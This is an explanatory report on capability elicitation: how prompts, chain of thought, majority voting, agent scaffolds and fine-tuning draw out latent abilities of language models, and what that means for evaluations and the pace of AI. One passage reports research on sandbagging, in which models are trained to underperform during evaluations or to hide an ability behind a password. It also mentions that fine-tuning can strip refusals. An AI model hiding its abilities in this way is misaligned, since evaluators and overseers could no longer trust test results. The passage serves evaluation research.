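# Capability elicitation and its effects on the speed and direction of AI development

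## What capability elicitation is and how it could affect the pace of AI

Capability elicitation means getting an existing AI model to do what it is able to do but does not do by default. People elicit capabilities by changing the text they give the model, building software around it, or training it further, rather than by training a new model from scratch. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, uses much the same definition in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its techniques include prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts and groups of model copies that criticise one another's answers.

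Capability elicitation can affect the pace of AI because it can make an existing system more capable, often for far less money than building a new one. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of work from 2023, reports that the methods surveyed had a one-time cost of less than 10% of the cost of initial training, and often less than 0.1%. Some of those methods also made the model up to about 100 times more expensive to run.

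### From initial training to an agent

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, and ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI built from several models, a chat window, web access and other parts. The model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text.

In initial training, or pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights so that its outputs fit the examples better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information but is awkward to use.

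All training after pre-training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure changes its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training can take a lot of computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* cites evidence that xAI used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training it.

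Other methods do not change the model's weights. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model, such as instructions, examples or a question. A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it take actions, see the results and continue until the task ends.

An experiment from March 2024 illustrates how much a model's performance can improve without repeating its pre-training. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, all built on the same base model, on 195 tasks in coding, question answering and similar work. With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then raised the figure to 38% by improving the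 prompts and tools and adding a second model to choose among eight candidate actions at each step, but this further rise was not statistically significant. The 5% may be too low because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, and the models are now old.

### One arithmetic question, asked four ways

Suppose someone asks a model with no tools and with step-by-step reasoning switched off, "What is 7,389 × 4,627?" (The answer is 34,188,903.) Paid chat products now tend to supply both tools and step-by-step reasoning automatically, which is itself a result of elicitation. The success rates in this example are illustrative, not measured.

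Someone asks the model a question with a numerical answer and tells it to reply with only the number. The model has to produce the first digits of the answer before writing down any working. Say it is right 10 times in 100.

Next the person adds an instruction to work in steps. The model writes out 7,389 times 4,000, then times 600, times 20 and times 7, and adds the four results. Suppose it is now right 70 times in 100. The prompt has changed, and the model produces more text, and so does more computation, before it answers, but its weights are the same. Whatever skill it has at small multiplications and addition was already there when it failed the direct question. This written-out working is called a chain of thought, and researchers have tested it on far more than arithmetic.

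Now the person gives the model a code tool. The model writes a single line of code, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model copies the result into its answer. Suppose it now gets 99 in 100 problems right. The weights are the same, and the model is no better at multiplying than it was. It chooses to use the tool and writes a correct line of code, and the code interpreter does the multiplication. When people report only a score, it is easy to miss that the system's ability has grown while the model's has not.

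Finally, the person takes the tool away, fine-tunes the model on a few thousand similar problems and asks the direct question again. Suppose the model now gets 60 in 100 right. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so this is no longer quite the same model. The training may have made the model more likely to use a procedure it already had, or it may have taught the model that procedure. The score is consistent with both explanations, so researchers would need separate experiments to tell which is right.

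### Latent capability, elicitation gap and overhang

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show in ordinary use, and that modest effort can bring out. The step-by-step multiplication is a clear example, because an instruction of a few words was enough to elicit it.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would achieve with the best available elicitation. Write *s*(*M*, *e*) for the score of model *M* under elicitation method *e*, and *E* for the set of methods that someone could apply with reasonable effort. If a tester used method *e₀*, then

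gap = (highest *s*(*M*, *e*) for any *e* in *E*) − *s*(*M*, *e₀*).

In the example, the gap is 99 − 10 = 89 points for a tester who asked directly, but 29 points for one who asked for steps. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the test, so a figure for a model's gap means little unless the test is named.

The limit on *E* also matters, because with unlimited further training a developer could teach a model many things it cannot do today, and almost every failure would count as a gap. In its guidelines for testers, METR sets the limit at "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which is open to argument but at least excludes building a different model.

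The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the similar phrase "evaluation gap" for a different problem, the poor match between pre-release tests and behaviour in the world, where systems often do worse than their test scores suggest. A model can have both problems at once, doing worse in real use than in tests while still being capable of more than it showed in either.

An overhang is unused capability that modest further effort could release quickly. It accumulates when many elicitation gaps, each specific to one model on one test, stay open. The LessWrong essay uses the word in this sense, and its readers dispute whether the overhang has grown.

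OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "overhang" differently, to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company measured depth of use by the amount of reasoning text its models generate, and found that subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber to the same plan. Much of that gap would close if people used features that already exist. As used here, the term also includes abilities that nobody has yet found a way to bring out.

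### Who elicits, and what they want

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already present in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team arrives with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and gains more from that than from the next chassis. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 after better post-training, with most of the pre-training unchanged. Others hold that post-training teaches new skills, and Lambert accepts that it sometimes does.

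Product builders want a system that does a particular job well enough for customers to pay for it. If they don't own the model, the prompt and the scaffold are most of what they can change. Coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code are products of this kind, though Claude Code comes from a model developer, Anthropic. Some executives now see this work as the main area of competition. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that OpenAI's goal for 2026, set by its head of product, Fidji Simo, is to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them.

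Safety evaluators work inside the developers, in government institutes such as AISI and in independent organisations such as METR. They want to know the most a model could do for a determined user, above all on dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks, whereas product builders care about what it does reliably. AISI also deliberately varies how much effort it puts into elicitation, because malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

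Users usually want to get their task done with little trouble, and most do not experiment much. OpenAI found that among people who use the paid business version of ChatGPT at least once a month, 19% had never used its data analysis and 14% had never used its reasoning. A minority experiment a lot, and because there are so many users, this minority can find methods that neither the developer nor the evaluators tried.

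### Why a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent

A success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. If a model solves a problem in a sound test, at least one method in *E* elicits the ability, which is enough to show that the model has it. To show that the ability is absent, a tester would have to show that no method in *E* works, and nobody can try them all. The best score a tester obtains is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A tester who had asked only the direct multiplication question would have correctly reported 10%, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model cannot multiply.

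Published studies often don't report how they elicited a model's capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. They examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether the mode was on or off, while by their estimate 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They also illustrate how small shortfalls compound. If a test falls short on nine settings and each lowers the measured performance by 5%, the test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what the model could do. At 10% each, it captures about 39%. This calculation assumes that the settings act independently, which they say is a simplification. They did not rerun any of the studies, so it is unknown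 how many negative findings would reverse under better conditions.

METR's guidelines help testers interpret a model's failures by sorting them according to how easily someone could fix them. Suppose a model gets a multiplication problem wrong. If a bug in the scaffold cut off the last digit of the question, METR calls the failure spurious because it reflects nothing about the model, and the tester should fix the bug or count the run as a success. If the model had to multiply without tools and made a mistake, the failure is "real" and has no obvious fix. The tester should make an honest attempt to remove such failures on practice tasks, then accept any that remain. If the model tried mental arithmetic when it could have written code, fixing the failure involves a tradeoff, because telling the model to use code everywhere might hurt its performance on other tasks. METR's staff describe the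 scheme as informed guesswork that they have not confirmed by experiment.

A model may also fail at a task because someone, or its own training, has hidden the ability. Models refuse some requests on ethical grounds, for example, and a small amount of fine-tuning can often remove the refusal. Experiments have also produced models that underperform specifically during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which elicitation techniques could recover it. Such tests have practical value because people have repeatedly drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

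If several competent teams try varied methods to elicit an ability and all fail, the model is less likely to have it. METR recommends a similar approach, in which testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and another team then tries to prove them wrong. Successes also need checking, because a model may have memorised the solution or guessed it.

### Five routes from elicitation to the pace of AI

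Elicitation could alter the speed or the direction of AI development in at least five ways.

- A company can sell a better product built on the same model. It improves the prompt, the scaffold or the fine-tuning and does not have to wait for the next pre-training run.
- Developers can absorb a method into later training. Once a request to work in steps has proved useful, for example, they can train the next model to work in steps without the request.
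- Safety tests can find more. When evaluators uncover a dangerous ability, or can no longer rule one out, a developer may delay the release or add safeguards, as several did in 2025 over the possibility that their models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.
- Results can draw investment. A demonstration of what a model does under skilled handling informs investors, rivals and governments about what is within reach, and they may respond with money and staff.
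- Researchers can change which designs they pursue. If tools, scaffolds or written-out reasoning bring large gains, more of the field's effort may go into systems built around them, and such systems may be easier or harder for people to inspect than the alternatives.

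## Prompting: what the wording of a request can draw out

Prompting is the easiest way to elicit a capability, because it changes only the text given to the model. In 2022, three techniques multiplied scores on school mathematics: putting worked examples in the prompt, asking the model to write out its steps, and collecting many answers and taking the most common one. Asking for steps adds much less to current models' performance, largely because developers now train models to reason in steps without being asked.

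### Worked examples

In few-shot prompting, a person puts a few solved examples before the real question. Someone who wants to sort film reviews by tone might paste in three reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and a fourth with no label. A language model continues text, and the most likely continuation here is a label for the fourth review. Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot.

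Examples that gave only the final answer, without the steps for reaching it, helped only a little on problems that take several steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 10.4% with no examples and 15.6% with eight. On MultiArith, an easier set, it scored 17.7% with no examples, 33.7% with two and 33.8% with eight.

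### Chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds intermediate steps to the example answers in a prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first explains that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It incorrectly answers 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked one it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

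PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 17.9% on GSM8K when the prompt contained eight examples with only the answers, and 56.9% when the examples also showed the working. The same change raised text-davinci-002's score from 15.6% to 46.9%. For comparison, Kojima and colleagues list a score of 33% for a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned for GSM8K.

The gains depended on the task and the model. PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without the working, and text-davinci-002 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a common-sense test. Small models often got worse too. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. The prompt seems to have drawn out an ability that the larger models had and the smaller ones mostly lacked.

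It also mattered who wrote the examples. On a task about tracking coin flips, one Google model scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. In an informal trial, two researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that got the model to do it perfectly. A tester who had stopped after the first two attempts would have recorded that the model lacked the ability.

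Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and fed that reasoning back with a second prompt asking for the final answer. With this method, text-davinci-002 got 78.7% of the MultiArith problems right, up from 17.7%, and its GSM8K score rose by about 30 points, to 40.7%. They also tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below the 17.7% scored with no phrase.

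Some of the apparent gains in this study came from how the testers collected the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the request for steps seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the testers used a different phrase to ask for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without any steps. The GSM8K gain remained under the same check.

### Why written steps help

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through the same layers once, so it does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. If the next token has to be the answer, a question with five dependent steps gets about as much computation as a question with one. Writing out the steps gives the model more passes through its layers. It also lets the model use intermediate results, because each pass includes the text written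 so far. In a word problem about apples, for example, once the model has written that 3 remain, it only has to add 6.

Wei and colleagues tested which of these matters by giving LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, several kinds of worked example. On GSM8K, it scored 6.5% with examples that gave only answers and 14.3% with examples that included written steps. It scored 6.4% when the examples led it to write a row of dots before answering, which adds computation but carries no results, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. The benefit therefore came from useful text written before the answer. However, the dots only partly test the effect of extra computation, because the row was only as long as the equation for the problem and so added less computation than a full chain of thought would.

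Written steps also give people something to inspect, which matters for oversight.

### Many attempts and a majority vote

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers and found that 46% of the chains of thought were nearly right, with a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. A second attempt might avoid the slip. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) built a method on this idea in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

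1. The person gives the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. The software generates many answers to the same question. Instead of always taking the likeliest next token, it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the attempts take different routes.
3. The software ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

Sampling 40 answers per question and taking the most common one raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much smaller model, with 20 billion weights, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM gave that answer did no better than simple counting, scoring 74.1%, because PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong answers. The method needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays, where two good answers will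 not be identical.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts is right 64.8% of the time, and one over 41 attempts about 90% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 35.2% with three attempts. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered over many values.

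Real attempts are less independent than this, because they come from the same weights and the same prompt. One error that Wei and colleagues collected came from a problem about cutting a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. A smaller version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, when the answer is 8. If a model misreads the units in most of its attempts, voting selects 24 however many attempts there are. In the extreme case, where a model is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its score at 60%.

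PaLM's results suggest that it was somewhere in between. If each attempt at every question had an independent 56.5% chance of being right, a vote among 40 attempts would have been right about 80% of the time even if all the wrong attempts gave the same answer, and more often if they didn't. The measured figure was 74.4%. This comparison is rough because the 56.5% was measured by choosing the most likely token at each step instead of sampling at random.

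Voting over 40 attempts also requires generating about 40 times as much text as a single attempt, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 attempts.

### How the gains have changed

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, ran three prompts on three OpenAI models, using GSM8K again. The first prompt was the question alone. The second added an instruction to think step by step. In the third, Khan told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and instructed it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, and show all the arithmetic. Khan tried all three models on 100 problems, then ran GPT-5 on 1,317.

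| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Step by step, with rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The rules worked better than the plain request for steps on GPT-4o but worse on GPT-5, a reversal that Khan calls the "Prompting Inversion". He argues that the rules kept the older model from making unwarranted assumptions but made the newer one read ordinary English too literally. On GPT-5 the rules did no worse than the bare question, but they cancelled the benefit of asking for steps.

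The evidence for the first half of the reversal is weak. Khan ran each problem once per prompt and gives no confidence intervals, and a lead of four problems in 100 could easily be chance. The gap on GPT-5, 31 problems out of 1,317, is less likely to be chance. But the study is one person's work on one test, and the identifier it gives for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model, so it is not certain which model he tested.

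The same table is also relevant to the simpler request for steps. On GSM8K, that request raised text-davinci-002's score by 30 points in 2022, GPT-4o's by 5 points and GPT-5's by 2.4 points. Much of the decline comes from the test's ceiling, because a model that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 points. The share of errors the request removed did not fall, at 34% for text-davinci-002 and 39% for GPT-5. The baselines also differ. The 2022 baseline prompt pushed the model to answer at once, whereas Khan's left GPT-5 free to write out steps unprompted.

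Newer models often write out steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to training data full of step-by-step solutions, and suggests that a chain-of-thought prompt may now conflict with the way a model tends to reason. Most leading models also have a built-in reasoning mode, and users now set its depth with a control instead of a phrase in the prompt. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI's reasoning models accept settings from "none" to "max", and customers pay for the reasoning as output.

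When that mode is off, asking for visible steps still produces much of the old gain. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that the request raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, from 39.4% to 60.6% on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students. The technique has lost most of its value in ordinary use because the product now does the same thing by default.

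Asking a model to reason step by step can also lower its score. *Omanic* (2026), a set of questions that each take several steps of reasoning, compares direct and chain-of-thought prompts on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did substantially better on the multiple-choice version but worse on the open-ended one, and its replies were about three times as long. The open-ended scoring compares the words of a reply with a reference answer, so some of the drop may reflect how the model presented its answers rather than whether they were right.

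### What prompting still does

Current models still need to be told what the person wants. A request to "summarise this contract" leaves out who will read the summary, how long it should be and which clauses matter, and even a better model cannot recover those facts if they aren't in its input. Format matters for a similar reason, especially when software has to read the reply. A correct answer in the wrong form can count as a failure, as the StrategyQA result showed.

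Examples remain useful as a source of context. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 techniques on ten software tasks, such as fixing bugs and translating code, using four models that included OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. It used ten versions of every prompt so that the results would not depend on one lucky or unlucky phrase. In one technique, software searches a collection of solved cases for those most similar to the current problem and puts them in the prompt. These cases can show a model how a particular team writes its tests, for instance, which a general instruction to think harder cannot do. The study found that tasks with complex logic called for different techniques than tasks that depend on context and examples.

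For a model that already reasons by default, a request to think step by step usually adds little, and detailed rules about how to reason may hurt its performance. To find out the most such a model can do, it is more useful to check its reasoning setting and give it the relevant facts. There are also some failures that no wording can fix. For example, a model that has to run a program to find out why it crashes needs a way to run it, however detailed the prompt's description of the crash.

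## Scaffolds: how the software around a model changes what it can do

A scaffold lets a model act on something outside the conversation and see the result. Estimates of how much a better scaffold raises a model's score range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Many of the largest gaps come from comparisons with scaffolds that suit the model badly or do not work properly. Competent scaffolds running the same strong model often differ by only a few points on coding tests, though one can cost several times as much to run as another.

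### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a fixed automation script by its ability to change course as it sees results. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program that crashes when someone leaves a date blank could try a different fix if its first one failed.

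1. The scaffold sends the model the request, some general instructions and a list of the actions it can ask for.
2. The model writes an action, such as a command that searches the code for the word "date".
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the conversation back to the model, which writes its next action. It might open a file, change a line or run the program's tests.
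5. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

Because the output goes back to the model, the model can correct itself. If the program still crashes after the change, the next input contains the error message, and the model can try something else. Researchers call a simple loop of this kind ReAct.

Scaffolds differ in how much of the loop they leave to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of coding agents, treats this as perhaps the most basic difference between designs. It notes that an agent has to search for the right part of the code when it directs itself, but not when the user directs the work.

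### What each added part is for

A plain loop tends to break down on long tasks, and engineers have added parts to deal with particular failures.

Tools are the actions a model can request. A single tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) is enough for much programming work, and mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, provides only that. Separate tools for reading, searching and editing files help models that write shell commands badly. They also let the scaffold catch careless changes. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold whose editing tool blocks changes to any file the model has not read. It also reports errors such as undefined names after an edit to Python code.

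Context management keeps the conversation in a long task from outgrowing the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. A scaffold can replace old command outputs with short placeholders, save the originals in files for the model to reopen, or ask the model to summarise the earlier part of the conversation.

A planning list helps when a model loses track of a long task or stops too early. The model writes a list of steps and updates it, and the scaffold puts the current list back into the model's input at every turn.

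Subagents are separate runs of the loop, each with a fresh history and a narrower job. One might search a large codebase and return a short report, which keeps the search details out of the main conversation. Another might check finished work. The extra runs cost money, and the main agent has to combine the reports.

Stored skills are written procedures for routine tasks, such as diagnosing a program that fails to build, so the model doesn't have to work them out each time. The prompt lists only each skill's name and purpose. The model loads the full text when it needs the skill, which keeps unused instructions out of its input.

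Fan and colleagues switched three of these parts on and off in one scaffold to measure what they contribute. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, all of them open. One of their tests was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects.

Context management helped much more when the context window was small. It raised the average success rate by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Without it, 78.7% of runs overflowed the smaller window and 8.7% overflowed the larger one. Saving old outputs so that the models could reopen them added no benefit, because the models almost never did so.

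The value of planning and tools depended on the model. The smallest Nemotron solved 13.6% of the tasks without a planning list and 25.2% with one, largely because fewer runs ended before the model had edited anything. Adding the list took the largest model from 67.8% to 65.8%, a difference that could be chance, but each task cost about 30% less. When the scaffold offered only the shell, the smallest model's score fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, and it often tried to call tools that did not exist. The largest model scored higher with only the shell, at 69.4%, and cost less than half as much.

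### How the model, the scaffold and the task interact

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines both whole scaffolds and their parts, starting from the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. Scores for the same model differed by up to 19.4 points between scaffolds, while scores for different Claude models in the same scaffold differed by 22.8 points. The scaffold therefore appears nearly as important as the model, but these figures compare extremes among entries people chose to submit.

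For a more controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues ran ten models in two scaffolds on three benchmarks, for a total of 60 configurations. The models were five versions each of Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese families of open models. The scaffolds were mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full open-source product.

On bug repair, stronger models generally gained less from an elaborate scaffold. There were already signs of this on the public leaderboard, where using the scaffold OpenHands instead of mini-SWE-agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points but raised that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, by only 5.47. In the controlled test, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.67 with the newest.

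The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode added little to the weakest, more to those in the middle and almost nothing to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model cannot use a complex scaffold reliably, while a strong one can fix many of the bugs without it. Some of these gaps are small, however, since 2.67 percentage points on 300 tasks is a difference of only eight tasks.

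The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, the agent can run an existing program but must write its own version from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On 70 of these tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Results were similar on GitTaskBench, where the agent must work out how to use an existing software project to complete a task. Bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine, and developers may have trained recent models for it specifically, so an elaborate scaffold helps less.

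To find out which parts helped, Hu and colleagues added them one at a time to mini-SWE-agent and ran two strong models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table gives the change in score from the basic scaffold.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold (score) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| With file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| With subagents for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
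| With context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| With all the parts tested | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

Planning lists helped both models slightly, and stored skills helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. Subagents with general roles, such as "architecture design", made both models worse, perhaps because their reports did not match the detailed demands of the task.

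Compression probably hurt because rebuilding a program requires many details from early in the run. This is consistent with the results of Fan and colleagues, whose largest gains came with small context windows, where runs would have stopped without compression. Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000 tokens before compressing the whole conversation, so compression could discard more useful information, and their models had less need of the space it freed.

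The added parts changed how often the agents tried out the original programs they were rebuilding. In the basic scaffold, one agent rebuilding jq, a program for processing data, tried the original 133 times, and its version passed 24.68% of the tests. With all the parts added, it tried the original 43 times and its version passed 68.17%. On a calendar program, the added parts instead increased the number of trials, from 3 to 45, and the pass rate rose from 61.74% to 75.18%.

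Hu and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning mode off and cut ProgramBench's usual limit of 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. The same scaffold parts might help less, or more, with a model that reasons at length before each action.

### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

METR mostly uses simple scaffolds, so its measurements of AI progress would be too low if elaborate ones helped strong models a great deal. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In February 2026, METR tested whether two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would give longer horizons.

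METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's own Triframe scaffold on GPT-5. Preliminary results suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR was comparing each commercial product with whichever of its two scaffolds seemed better for that model. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct. Before each action, one model call gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then runs the highest-rated action.

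Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens per run, and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR then recalculated the horizons on many random samples of the results, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

Opus in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it approached its token limit, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, but the horizon barely changed. The tests had other weaknesses, since METR's connections to the two products were still rough and it used plain GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had made for Codex. METR thought that version might do better in Codex but doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

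The setting may also have put the commercial products at a disadvantage. People usually check on Claude Code and Codex while the tools are working, but nobody was there during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wanted it. Opus in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway.

METR's result fits Hu and colleagues' finding that stronger models need less help on familiar coding tasks. But it covers only two models from 2025 and does not rule out larger gains on work like rebuilding a whole program.

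### Why published effects range from almost nothing to more than 30 points

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the largest published scaffold effects. It cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the same models in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software tasks, and in a generalist scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. The two scaffolds differ in many ways at once, a problem the paper acknowledges in public comparisons generally, so the gaps can't be attributed to any one of those differences, though other studies do point to causes.

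#### A poor match between the scaffold and the model

A scaffold can discard information that a model relies on. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in two scaffolds in September 2026. The Standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

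| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the same weights, Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Adapter. Even with its reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter than it did at its maximum reasoning setting in the Standard scaffold. On games it solved in both scaffolds, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Adapter.

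OpenAI had described the problem in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra found an even larger gap.

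Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. The Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Widely shared posts and articles misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison without explaining the difference in scaffolds.

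#### Faulty connections

A poor connection to the test can also lower a scaffold's score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a benchmark study by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. METR had to rescore some runs because its software rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. A tester who missed faults like these could wrongly report a large scaffold effect.

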